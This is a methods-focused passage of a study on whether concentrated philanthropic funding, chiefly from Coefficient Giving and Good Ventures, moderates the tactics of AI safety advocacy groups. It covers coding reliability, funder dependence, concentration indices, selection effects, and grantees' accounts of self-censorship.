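Two people should code every item independently. Their raw agreement rate can overstate how reliable the coding is, because most AI safety statements are quiet and two careless coders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement, then dividing the result by the difference between perfect agreement and chance agreement.

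Suppose two coders sort 100 statements into inside and outside tactics. Each puts 80 inside and 20 outside, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Many researchers want at least 0.8. The shortfall matters because the disagreements are all about which statements count as outside tactics, the rare category the study most needs. At least one coder put 25 statements in that category, but both did so for only 15 of them. The investigator should calculate kappa before the coders discuss their differences, then clarify the rules and have them code new statements.

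Coders may also score a group by its reputation. People who follow the field expect PauseAI to sound radical and a university institute to sound careful. Removing the names of groups, staff and funders from the texts would help, and the coders should not know who funds whom. To estimate the bias, the investigator can give some coders the same texts with the names left in. If the average score for bluntness rises from 1.2 to 1.6 when PauseAI's name appears, 0.4 points come from reputation. A language model could code thousands of press releases cheaply, but it might recognize a group from its phrasing, so people should check a sample of its work.

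### Two statements coded

FAR.AI, a technical research organization, opened a January 2026 announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, by saying that new commitments would enable "a significant expansion of our research capabilities and field-building initiatives". The sentence scores 0 for form because it describes research and training. It contains no request, so it scores 0 for demand and has no target. It also scores 0 for bluntness, but this means little because few research groups would mention extinction in a funding announcement.

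AIGSI and AISGF, two linked organizations that do public outreach, describe using "targeted advertising" and a chatbot to explain why people should care that AI "might literally kill everyone". This is a public campaign, so it scores 2 for form, and its target is the public. It scores 2 for bluntness because "might" presents extinction as possible without saying it is likely. The demand is harder to code, but it should score 0 because in this passage the organizations want people to care about the danger but propose no law or pause.

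A coder who knew the field might give it a 3, because the same page says that the organizations support allies such as MIRI, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. But that would score the organizations on their allies' positions. If AIGSI and AISGF call for a halt elsewhere, the coder will find it in another document and score it there.

### How much of a group's income comes from one funder

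To calculate funder dependence, an investigator divides a funder's payments to a group by the group's total income over the same period. Most larger US charities file Form 990, which gives the group's total revenue, but the public copy normally leaves out donors' names. The investigator therefore has to find the payments in funders' records, such as Coefficient Giving's grant database or funders' tax returns. Private foundations list their grants on Form 990-PF. Funders that file Form 990 report grants of more than $5,000 to other American organizations on one of its schedules.

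Tax returns can be used to trace grants on a large scale. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) used tax forms from 685,397 nonprofits to identify nearly one million grants to institutions involved in science and higher education. AI safety has far fewer groups, but the returns arrive slowly. With an extension, a charity can file its 2025 return as late as November 2026. Groups based abroad, such as ControlAI in Britain, may not file one.

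Barker's figures for Highlander show how quickly dependence on foundations can change. In 1957 foundations gave the school about $4,000 of its $39,000 income, or 10 percent. The next year they gave more than $73,000 out of nearly $114,300, or 64 percent. A study that measured dependence once a decade could classify Highlander as dependent or independent, based on which year it measured.

Grants that cover several years can create false jumps in measured dependence. Suppose Brakeline, the hypothetical protest group, receives a three-year grant of $3 million in 2024 and raises $500,000 a year from other donors. If its accounts record the whole grant in 2024, dependence is 86 percent that year and zero in the next two. If the grant is spread over the three years, dependence is 67 percent each year, which better reflects how the staff would experience it. FAR.AI's $30 million is a sum of commitments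 made in 2025, so it can't simply be compared with one year's income either.

A funder that provides a low share of a group's annual income can also have strong leverage at a particular moment. In 1960 SNCC relied on the AFL-CIO, the American labor federation, to pay for a conference. Barker recounts that the federation threatened to withhold the money if the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin spoke, and SNCC gave in. Alongside the annual share, an investigator should note whether there was any project, salary or event that only one funder could have paid for.

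Some groups limit their dependence on purpose. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. This can produce an implicit match, in which a dollar from another donor brings in about one more from Good Ventures. If such a rule held Good Ventures to half of a group's income, the group would lose two dollars whenever another donor withdrew one, because Good Ventures' share would have to fall by the same amount. The other donors therefore have more influence than their share suggests. Groups that set such limits may also have already been more independent-minded, so the limit is a possible confounder.

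### Money that the records miss

Regranting hides where money originally came from. FAR.AI's announcement lists the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Coefficient Giving among its principal supporters. Open Philanthropy had funded the center heavily, so some of the support may trace back to the same source. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes another case, Lightcone Commons, a new grant program whose first funders include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund.

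An investigator can calculate dependence from direct grants alone or also trace regranted money to its origin. Suppose Brakeline gets 20 percent of its income directly from Good Ventures and 40 percent from a regranting fund that gets 60 percent of its own money from Good Ventures. Direct dependence is 20 percent. Tracing the fund's money adds 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percentage points, for a total of 44 percent. The direct figure is the better measure if the fund's managers choose grantees freely, but the traced figure is better if they worry about what Good Ventures would think.

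Anonymous gifts leave a gap of unknown size in funding records. When donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity, the tax return lists the sponsor as the source. Public First Action, as a 501(c)(4) organization, doesn't have to disclose its donors. The only public donor Transformer found was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it went toward influencing federal elections. The $5.5 million for super PACs must therefore have come from others. Anthropic supplied 78 percent of the group's income if the others gave only that amount, but half if they gave $20 million.

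When some donors are unknown, a range is more accurate than a single number. If Brakeline has an income of $2 million, with $1 million from Good Ventures, $600,000 from other known donors and $400,000 from unknown ones, its dependence on Good Ventures is between 50 and 70 percent. Even a complete financial record would miss some kinds of support. Walker points out that foundations also give technical help and start new organizations. A group that a funder helped to create may feel dependent on it long after the first grant runs out.

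### How concentrated the field's money is

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and opposes the AI safety field, has made the most detailed attempt to total its funding. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her October 2026 map puts the field's funding at about $2.879 billion and attributes $2.034 billion of it, or 71 percent, to Coefficient Giving.

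The Herfindahl index measures concentration by adding up the squares of all funders' shares. It equals 1 if one funder supplies everything and 0.05 if 20 funders give equal amounts. Coefficient Giving's 71 percent share alone contributes 0.50. The index would be barely higher than that if thousands of tiny donors gave the remaining 29 percent, and 0.59 if one donor gave it all. Either way, the field is about as concentrated as one with two equal funders. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 0.18, although the guidelines concern businesses, not donors.

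A friendlier source gives almost the same result as Weiss-Blatt, who has reasons to make both the total and the concentration look large. The funder bulletin, a guide for people seeking grants, lists about $554 million in AI safety giving for 2025. Coefficient Giving's $400 million is 72 percent of that, and the index is 0.54. Both counts depend on published grants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The bulletin leaves out Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants, which would raise its share to 76 percent if they came to another $100 million.

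Weiss-Blatt's total also mixes past grants with projections, so the result could be too high or too low. If $1 billion of Coefficient Giving's amount is a projection and everything else is past giving, its share of past grants falls to 55 percent and the index to between 0.30 and 0.51. If $300 million of the other funders' money is projected instead, Coefficient Giving's share rises to 79 percent and the index to between 0.62 and 0.67.

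The result also depends on the period measured. For 2026, the bulletin forecasts $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. Coefficient Giving's share would then be about 56 percent and the index just under 0.4, even though its own giving would have more than doubled. The older figures are more useful for explaining why the field was quiet before 2023, and the newer ones for judging what funding a protest group can hope for now.

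The choice of which donors to count can change a funder's share even more. Weiss-Blatt explained in an earlier post, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, that one of her totals, $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it brought the total to about $1.5 billion. A funder with 60 percent of the smaller total would have only 34 percent of the larger one. But most of that $665 million was Buterin's gift of cryptocurrency, which the institute could spend over many years. Adding it to other funders' completed grants therefore counts unspent money as if it had already been granted.

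At the other extreme, the conservative Bull Moose Project says the donors around Coefficient Giving have spent $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. That figure is twice Weiss-Blatt's total, but it includes political donations and probably gifts to other causes, since Moskovitz and Tuna have given more than $5 billion to all causes. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies that AI safety received only $450 million to $750 million in total in 2024. Coefficient Giving accepts that funding is concentrated in its hands and says other funders could correct its blind spots.

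No version of the index shows whether funders are independent of one another. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. The index counts them as separate, but a crash in AI companies' value could make both cut their grants at once.

### Whether to count the adviser or the payer

All these calculations treat Coefficient Giving as one funder, but it mostly recommends grants that others pay for. In late 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argued with Muehlhauser over how much of that money came from Good Ventures. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, including for his own team, which worked on AI governance and policy. Habryka offered to bet that the share for 2024 was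 above 90 percent, but accepted that it could be substantially lower in AI governance, where he knew less.

Muehlhauser pointed to a counterexample, which Habryka took to be a project that raised about $20 million a year from donors other than Good Ventures. Habryka credited Open Philanthropy with only half of that, or $10 million a year, because other people had helped bring those donors in. By comparison, Good Ventures gave about $600 million on Open Philanthropy's advice. Other donors would have needed to give about $32 million a year to pass 5 percent, the equivalent of three such projects, and Habryka knew of no others that size.

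Later figures suggest that the answer depends on this question of credit. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, more than twice the 2024 amount, so the 2024 amount was probably about $100 million or somewhat less. With $600 million from Good Ventures, that puts Good Ventures' share at about 86 percent, well short of Habryka's 95 percent. If Open Philanthropy deserves credit for only half of the $100 million, the share rises to 92 percent and Habryka would win his bet. By 2025, when total giving was around $1 billion, Good Ventures' share had fallen to roughly 80 percent. These figures cover every cause, from global health to farm animals, and the split for AI safety could be quite different.

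That split has a large effect on the index. If Good Ventures paid 95 percent of the $400 million in the bulletin and 20 other donors shared the rest equally, the index for 2025 would be 0.49. If it paid only 60 percent, the index would be 0.21. The right version depends on the form of the channeling hypothesis being tested. Moskovitz's Anthropic shares and Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some conservative groups could influence only the money he and Tuna control, so a test of their influence should group grants by payer. Green-Lowe's complaint about grantmakers' research backgrounds applies to all the money those grantmakers recommend, whoever the donor is, and a test of it should group grants by adviser.

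## Comparing groups with different funders

If funding moderated AI safety, groups that Good Ventures funds should use milder tactics than other groups. They may well do so, but that difference would prove little by itself, because a funder that prefers mild tactics can choose groups that already use them. Sociologists faced a similar problem when they studied American charities that take government money.

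### Government money and political activity

Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004), in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, tested the common fear that public money makes charities politically passive. They saw reasons to expect an effect in either direction. A charity may keep quiet to protect its grant, or applications and reports may leave it little time for politics. It may also misunderstand the law. In a 2000 survey, 68 percent of nonprofit executives wrongly believed that a group with government funding could not lobby. But a charity with a government contract has a reason to lobby for more money, and officials who need the charity to run a service cannot easily punish it.

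Their first data set was a 1998 survey of 1,236 religious congregations, which asked about eight political activities, including lobbying, voter registration and demonstrations. Only 3 percent of congregations received government money for social services. Of those, 59 percent had engaged in at least one of the activities, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Thirty-one percent of the funded congregations had organized or joined a demonstration or march, compared with 9 percent of the others.

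An outgoing congregation might both apply for grants and go on marches without either causing the other. The researchers therefore built a measure of community involvement from seven other activities, such as hosting outside groups and inviting social workers to speak. They adjusted for this measure and for size, religious tradition, racial makeup and other characteristics. Congregations with government money still did more of all eight activities, although only four differences were statistically significant. Their odds of taking part in a demonstration or march were about 3.6 times as high.

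The second set of data followed nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul from 1980 to 1994, so the researchers could check whether funding in one period predicted lobbying in the next. Among groups with government money in 1980, 35 percent lobbied over the following four years, compared with 13 percent of groups without it. The researchers then ran 12 analyses, covering four periods and three ways of measuring government funding. All 12 adjusted for community involvement, and those for the last three periods also adjusted for earlier lobbying. Three showed that funded groups were more likely to lobby, and the other nine showed no clear difference.

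Lobbying might also have brought in government funding. When the researchers reversed the analysis, they found a significant link between lobbying and a later rise in government funding in 5 of 24 tests. Chance alone would produce about one, so lobbying probably had some effect on funding. They concluded that government funding had either no effect on political activity or a positive one. By contrast, organizations in the European Union's lobbying register that got a larger share of their budgets from governments spent less on lobbying.

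The American result offers limited reassurance about AI safety. A government-funded charity can defend its income by being politically active, because much nonprofit lobbying targets the government that funds it. A group with a Good Ventures grant can't protect that grant by demonstrating outside OpenAI. Good Ventures also has no legal duty to provide a service that only a few groups can deliver, so its grantees have less power over it than a city's only homeless shelter has over the city.

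Selection is a greater threat in AI safety than it was in this study. Chaves and colleagues recognized that politically inactive charities might be more likely to seek government money. They worried less about this because it would make funded charities look quieter, and the funded charities in their study looked more active. In AI safety, funded groups are expected to be quieter, and this kind of selection would produce that result even if the money had no effect.

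The study also has limited evidence on groups that depend heavily on one funder, the case that matters most for AI safety. Only seven congregations got more than 10 percent of their income from government, and none got more than 27 percent, so the survey cannot show what happens to a group that gets 80 percent from one source. In Minneapolis and St. Paul, between 15 and 20 percent of the nonprofits got more than two-thirds of their income from government, and the researchers found no consistent sign that heavy dependence changed the result. But the number of groups they interviewed fell from 229 in 1980 to 156 in 1994, and small or new groups were the most likely to drop out. If those groups closed for lack of money, the study would have missed part of any selective growth. It also recorded whether groups were politically active but not what they asked for, so a charity that stopped opposing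 welfare cuts and started lobbying for its own contract would look equally active before and after the change.

### Eight AI safety groups

The table below compares eight groups. Its last column gives the most confrontational form of action each group is known to use, on the earlier scale from 0 (research or training) to 3 (protest).

| Group | Founded | Legal form | Main known funders | Tactics | Form |
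|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2023 | Dutch foundation with charity status | Future of Life Institute (largest) | Protests, public outreach, training volunteers | 3 |
| PauseAI US | 2024 | US 501(c)(3) charity | Individual donors, Future of Life Institute | Protests, lobbying | 3 |
| ControlAI | 2023 | British nonprofit | Unconfirmed | Briefing legislators, advertising, work with online creators | 2 |
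| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | US 501(c)(3) charity | Vitalik Buterin | Open letters, policy advocacy, grantmaking | 2 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000 | US 501(c)(3) charity | Jaan Tallinn and others; past Open Philanthropy grants | Research, public case for a halt | 2 |
| METR | 2022; independent since 2023 | US 501(c)(3) charity | The Audacious Project and many others | Testing AI models, assessing risks with AI companies | 1 |
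| Epoch AI | 2022 | US nonprofit | Coefficient Giving | Research and data on AI progress | 0 |
| Horizon Institute | 2022 | US 501(c)(3) charity | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | Policy fellowships | 0 |

The two groups that clearly receive money through Coefficient Giving today, Epoch AI and the Horizon Institute, both score 0, while the five with other known main funders average 2.2. This gap seems to support the channeling hypothesis, but its size depends on whether past grantees count as funded. Open Philanthropy was still funding the Future of Life Institute in 2020, when it granted $176,000, and it has also funded MIRI. If both groups count as funded, the averages become 1.0 and 2.3, and the gap shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.3.

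Founding dates also complicate the comparison. The Horizon Institute and Epoch AI began in 2022, before ChatGPT, and both PauseAI organizations began after it. METR, which measures AI models' capabilities and risks, also began in 2022, and it is almost as mild as the two groups that Coefficient Giving funds. Eight groups chosen because they are well known also can't represent the field. Adding ten university institutes with government grants would lower the average for groups outside Good Ventures' reach without changing what any group does.

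METR is a useful exception because it is quiet and has many donors. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a joint funding effort. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) lists the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott among the project's backers. METR also names Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and people from the trading firm Jane Street as supporters, but not Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. It is still connected to the field's usual donors, since it also lists a pooled fund run by Longview Philanthropy and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

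A better explanation for METR's tactics is that its work requires cooperation from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged that free access to the companies' models gives the group conflicting incentives. An organization that picketed OpenAI might find it harder to get access to its models. METR could therefore be mild for reasons unrelated to philanthropists, and comparing groups only by their funding would miss its dependence on the companies, which may matter more.

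In contrast, Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, lists nine grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, worth $47.8 million in total, including $22.7 million from the latest. It was a research group from the start, and there is no sign that it wanted to organize demonstrations and gave up the idea for a grant, so its case fits selective growth much better than conversion.

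ControlAI would be one of the most informative groups if its donors were clearer, because it started at about the same time as PauseAI and is just as critical of the older AI safety field. Transformer's guide to the protest groups describes ControlAI's origins and tactics but not who funds it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, besides briefing legislators, ControlAI has begun working with makers of popular online videos. AI safety advocates have approached the hosts of Veritasium, a YouTube science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. Reaching an audience of that size is an outside tactic, even though it doesn't involve protest.

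Legal form does not clearly separate the groups either. PauseAI US, METR and the Horizon Institute are all 501(c)(3) charities, but they score 3, 1 and 0. PauseAI's *Legal Information* shows that the Dutch foundation has held tax-deductible charity status since February 2024, and its official plan for 2026 lists protests among its activities.

### How selection produces a gap

A comparison like the one in the table can be very misleading. Suppose a field has ten groups, four of which protest from the day they start. A funder backs five of the six quiet groups and changes no group's tactics. None of the five funded groups protests, while four of the five unfunded ones do. The comparison shows a gap of 80 percentage points, although the rate of conversion is zero.

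Looking at the same groups before the grants would reveal the mistake. The gap was already 80 points then, so the money added nothing to it. But most AI safety groups are young, and many received a grant within months of starting, so they may have no earlier period to examine.

The size of the gap does not help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the funder backs four quiet groups and one of the protesting groups, which then stops protesting to keep its grant. None of the five funded groups now protests, while three of the five unfunded groups do. The gap is 60 points, smaller than in the previous example, although this time the funder has changed a group's tactics. An investigator who treated a bigger gap as stronger evidence of pressure on grantees would rank the two cases in the wrong order.

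The first funder could still have changed the field a great deal without pressing any grantee to change its tactics. If each of the ten groups starts with five staff, 20 of the 50 people in the field, or 40 percent, work for groups that protest. If each funded group then grows to 30 staff and the others stay the same size, the field has 175 staff, and only 20 of them, or 11 percent, work for groups that protest. If the funder had chosen its five grantees at random, two of them would on average have been protest groups, and the share would have stayed at about 40 percent. The funder's preference for quiet groups therefore lowered protest groups' share of the workforce by about 29 percentage points.

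A newcomer looking for a job will find 150 positions at the funded groups and only 25 elsewhere. A study that found grants don't change grantees would therefore leave the most important form of the channeling hypothesis untested.

Groups also sort people by tactics without funders' involvement, as PauseAI did when it broke with Stop AI's future founders over illegal actions. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 statement on AI risk, hired the podcast host John Sherman to lead its public engagement. According to Transformer, it soon parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risks. He then started his own organization to tell the public about the risk of extinction. Such splits widen the differences in tactics between groups, and funders who prefer moderate groups may then choose among organizations that already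 differ.

### A protest group with a large foundation behind it

PauseAI uses outside tactics despite relying on a rich patron, which counts against the view that such reliance is enough to moderate a movement. Goldman reports that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, a large foundation. The institute also uses outside tactics, and its own funding is highly concentrated. It describes Buterin as its largest donor by far and says that he has no role in its decisions.

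The money has not stopped PauseAI from marching. In February 2026 it helped lead a march through London that started at OpenAI's offices. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a crowd that extended well beyond people who follow AI policy. The protesters the reporter spoke to had not been following Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the main AI story that week.

The strength of this counterexample depends on how much of PauseAI's income comes from the institute. A group's largest funder could supply 80 percent of its money or 20 percent. PauseAI's budget is so small that even a modest grant could make up a large share of it. The natural place to start is the Dutch foundation's accounts for its first financial year, which ran from February 2024 to the end of 2025.

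The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to the group. In a late 2024 fundraising appeal, PauseAI US put its salaries at $260,000 a year and its events and operating costs at $31,500 to $39,000. The grant would have covered about two-thirds of that budget, though the group may have grown since.

The institute's description of the grant includes a message for the group to emphasize: "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." PauseAI US had already argued in its 2024 appeal that nobody knows how to build powerful AI safely and that developers should wait until somebody does. So although the description could look like a funder telling a group what to say, the institute seems to have paid PauseAI US to keep saying what it was already saying, which is also selection, but by a funder with different preferences from Good Ventures'.

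The grant description mentions public awareness and community engagement but not protest. The institute may have meant the money for work other than protest, or it may count demonstrations as public awareness. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because if the grant pays for outreach that PauseAI US would have done anyway, the group can spend its other income on demonstrations.

Before this grant, PauseAI US relied on individual donors, and one of them probably supplied most of the $100,000 raised by its 2024 appeal. He gave one bitcoin, worth roughly $90,000 at the time. He wanted a worldwide moratorium on developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and he complained that the big AI safety funders still overwhelmingly favored technical work. A group can therefore depend heavily on one donor and still protest regularly if that donor supports protest.

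These cases help separate the effect of concentrated funding from the effect of the main funder's preferences. Suppose a field has two funders, one that gives 1 percent of its money to protest groups and another that gives 20 percent. If the first supplies 90 percent of the field's money, protest groups receive 2.9 percent of the total (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20). If the two funders are equally large, protest groups receive 10.5 percent. Concentration matters a great deal here because the funders disagree. If both gave 1 percent to protest groups, those groups would receive 1 percent of the total however the money was divided, so breaking up the larger funder would not change their share.

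At least one substantial funder, the Future of Life Institute, will pay for protest groups, which makes the first case more realistic than the second. But the institute's *2025 Grants* page highlights eight projects, none of which it describes as protest. Several try to reach the public through unusual channels, such as a film and television company, a faith-based initiative in Utah and a project on AI and family life. One grant supports a fellowship for people who want careers in European AI policy, a classic inside tactic. The page covers only some of that year's grants, but it suggests that the institute funds many kinds of work rather than just the confrontational wing.

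Buterin's gift also worked differently from most grants. The Future of Life Institute did little fundraising in 2025 and covered its deficit from funds that serve as an endowment. A donor who has already handed over the money can't threaten to withhold it, while the funder of a one-year grant can refuse to renew it within months. The institute's boldness may therefore come more from secure funding than from a bold donor.

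The channeling hypothesis also predicts that, among groups that receive the same share of their income from Good Ventures, those with five-year grants should be more willing to campaign than those with one-year grants. A group with four years of funding left should be less afraid that campaigning will lose it the next grant. The length of the grant should make little difference if groups are quiet because the funder picked quiet groups. The funder may also give longer grants to groups it trusts to stay quiet, so the investigator would again have to look at each group's tactics before the grant.

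### Applicants near the funding line

Distributing grants by lottery would be the best way to remove selection bias, but no major AI safety funder is likely to do this for large organizations. If a funder scores applications and funds those above a cutoff, a close substitute is to compare applicants just above it with those just below. The two groups are probably similar apart from the grant, so if their tactics later diverge, the grant is a likely cause.

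The Long-Term Future Fund is a promising place to try this because its managers rate applications from −5 to +5. Suppose the funding cutoff is an average score of 2.5, and an investigator compares 30 applicants just above it with 30 just below who had similar plans when they applied. Suppose also that two years later, three of the funded applicants and seven of the unfunded ones are campaigning in public. The difference is 13 percentage points, but with so few applicants the margin of error is about plus or minus 19 points, so the true effect could be zero. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this large, the investigator would need about 120 applicants on each side of the cutoff.

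AI safety has too few organizations with borderline applications to compare, but there may be enough individuals among the fund's applicants. An investigator could check whether people who narrowly missed a grant were more likely to join a protest group than people who narrowly received one. The result would be better evidence about careers than about how an established organization responds to its main funder.

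Dropping applicants who leave the field can also distort the comparison. Suppose that 9 of the 30 unfunded applicants run out of money and leave, and that none of the 9 had campaigned. If the investigator drops them, the campaigning rate among the unfunded rises from 7 in 30 (23 percent) to 7 in 21 (33 percent), and the apparent effect of a grant grows from 13 percentage points to 23.

This design would need the scores, the exact rule for using them, every rejected application and a record of what each applicant did later. The investigator would also have to know which rejected applicants found money elsewhere, because one who gets the same amount from another donor is a poor example of an unfunded applicant. Funders would have to check that managers did not move favored applicants above the cutoff. Coefficient Giving appears to weigh applications without fixed scores, so it may have no cutoff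 to study.

Even a perfect comparison of applicants near the funding line would miss a preference against protest groups if the funder scored them all too low to come near it. To look for such a preference in the same records, outside assessors could rate each applicant's competence from a version of the application that conceals its tactics. Suppose they judge 40 applicants equally competent, 20 planning demonstrations and 20 planning briefings. If the funder supported 2 of the first group and 10 of the second, competence would be a poor explanation for the difference. The assessors would need to see more than a written plan, because management problems and blunt advocacy can be hard to disentangle, as they are at the Center for AI Policy.

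### The same group under different funders

Following one group through a change of funder controls for differences between founders, but not for outside events. Founders who disliked mass protests before the change will still dislike them afterward. But a group that lost its main grant in early 2023 might have become bolder because of ChatGPT's release, not the lost grant.

To estimate the effect of a change in funding, an investigator needs to compare the group with others whose funding stayed the same. Suppose outside tactics account for 5 percent of a group's public activities while Good Ventures supplies most of its income, and 20 percent after Good Ventures' share of that income falls sharply. Over the same period, the figure at comparable groups with unchanged funding rises from 10 to 18 percent. The first group's increase is 15 points and the others' is 8, so the change in funding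 might explain the remaining 7. For that estimate to be credible, the use of outside tactics should have been changing at about the same rate in the first group and the others before the funding changed.

The investigator also has to know why the funding changed, since a funder may leave because of a group's tactics. A better case is a funder that leaves an entire subject area for reasons unrelated to the groups' tactics, because it drops quiet and confrontational groups alike. The investigator needs records of monthly grant payments, dated public activities and the funder's reasons for leaving, preferably from documents written at the time.

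METR's change in donation policy provides a small natural experiment. Barnes once wrote that METR would accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. An investigator could compare how critical its reports were before and after the change. If they were equally critical, employees' donations were probably not restraining METR, though its need for access to the companies' models could still do so.

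Branches of one network could also be compared, because they share a name and a demand. PauseAI's French branch, for example, has more than 100 paying members and its own payroll. If branches funded by members' fees protest more than those that need grants, funding may be part of the reason. But French political culture could also explain a difference, so an investigator would want branches of each kind from several countries.

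### Founders with the same views before the grant

Where there is no funding line and no change of funder, an investigator can compare groups whose founders held similar views before they received funding. In an invented example, 20 groups have founders who supported protest before applying for money, and 20 have founders who opposed it. A funder backs 5 of the first 20 and 15 of the second. The table shows how many groups in each category later protest.

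| Founder's earlier view | Funded groups that protest | Unfunded groups that protest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported protest | 2 of 5 (40%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | 20 points |
| Opposed protest | 0 of 15 (0%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 0 points |
| All groups | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 35 points |

The raw gap is 35 points. Comparing founders who held the same view of protest leaves a gap of 20 points among those who supported it and none among the others, an average of 10. More than two-thirds of the raw gap therefore came from the funder's choice of founders, and the rest might be an effect of the money. The remaining gap is entirely among founders who supported protest, which is what one would expect if grants discourage confrontation.

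Founders' earlier views are easier to find in AI safety than in most movements, because many of its members argued on public forums for years before founding organizations. An investigator could collect what each founder posted before first applying for funding, remove the names, and have coders score the posts for attitudes to protest and to AI companies. Old grant applications and interviews would help with founders who seldom wrote in public. Interviews alone would be less reliable, since people who run an organization that avoids protest may come to believe they always preferred to work that way. Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, says she was refused funding, and her account would also need to be checked against documents from the time.

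The pairs should also match on founding date, country and experience, but not on whether the group describes itself as a research institute or a campaign. Founders who anticipated funders' preferences may have set up a research institute instead of a campaign, and comparing it only with other research institutes would hide that effect.

The same danger applies to the founders' views. Someone who learned about AI safety in 2019 through a course or fellowship that Open Philanthropy paid for may have picked up a dislike of protest there. Matching this person with an equally cautious founder from outside the field would treat the caution as a personal trait, although the funder may have helped create it. The most useful evidence would therefore be what founders wrote before they took part in anything the funder supported. For many, that means before they had heard of AI safety, when they may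 have had opinions about climate marches or animal rights protests but none about AI.

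## What grantees say about censoring themselves

Only the people involved know what they deleted from a draft or decided not to propose, so comparing groups from the outside can't reveal it. Several people have said publicly that worry about funding makes the field more cautious, but most of them had lost funding, had failed to get it, or were describing somebody else. Current grantees who admit to softening a public statement to keep a grant are hard to find.

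### Habryka's account of unspoken limits

The most detailed accusation comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure. In a 2024 comment, he wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who would not say strange or controversial things or annoy its allies. He said it would never state these conditions, but groups that failed to infer and follow them would get less and less money, or none. He thought grantees could safely criticize OpenAI because Open Philanthropy's relations with the company had already collapsed. He considered criticizing Anthropic slightly risky, and thought mixing criticism with praise was safer than telling the company to stop.

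Habryka knew part of this from experience, since Open Philanthropy had cut most of Lightcone's funding. He also said that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed to him that the organization could generally no longer fund groups that did any work in certain areas, however good their other work was. He suggested that doubters ask the staff, which makes this the easiest of his claims to check. He pieced together much of the rest from things he had heard and labeled the comment speculation, though he was confident of the broad trends.

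Habryka overstated some of this. His list of pioneers who could not get money from Open Philanthropy included Joe Carlsmith, who was on its staff at the time. He explained that he meant money for the work each person thought most important, and he accepted another researcher on similar terms as a counterexample.

His own case also provides little evidence about protest. The areas he described included building the rationalist community and studying whether AI systems could be sentient. Moskovitz told him that he did not want to discover he had paid to give a platform to somebody he loathed. A donor could feel that way without objecting to a march outside OpenAI. Lightcone's loss is therefore better evidence that the money came with unstated conditions than that those conditions favored inside tactics.

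Habryka developed the argument in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast episode from April 2025. He said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy therefore couldn't fund a project that wasn't obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, even if closer study would have shown that it was safe. Such a rule would especially disadvantage protest groups, because a demonstration looks risky to anyone who considers it only briefly.

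The hosts, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, one listener pointed out that Moskovitz had repeatedly rejected the focus on reputation as too narrow. Moskovitz had said that his energy, attention and political influence were also limited, and that he felt responsible for what his grantees did.

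But Moskovitz partly confirmed that groups are not told what the limits are. The same listener quoted him as saying that he would not explain specific decisions because critics used any extra information against him, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". In an earlier exchange, he had accepted Habryka's view that his decisions had a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. His agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he was relying on Habryka's knowledge of how people felt.

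Funders can also say little out of consideration. Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly*, which describes guidance for its staff, explains that staff often conceal how interested they are in a kind of work so that nobody makes plans around money that may never come. It advises them to admit openly that they are holding something back.

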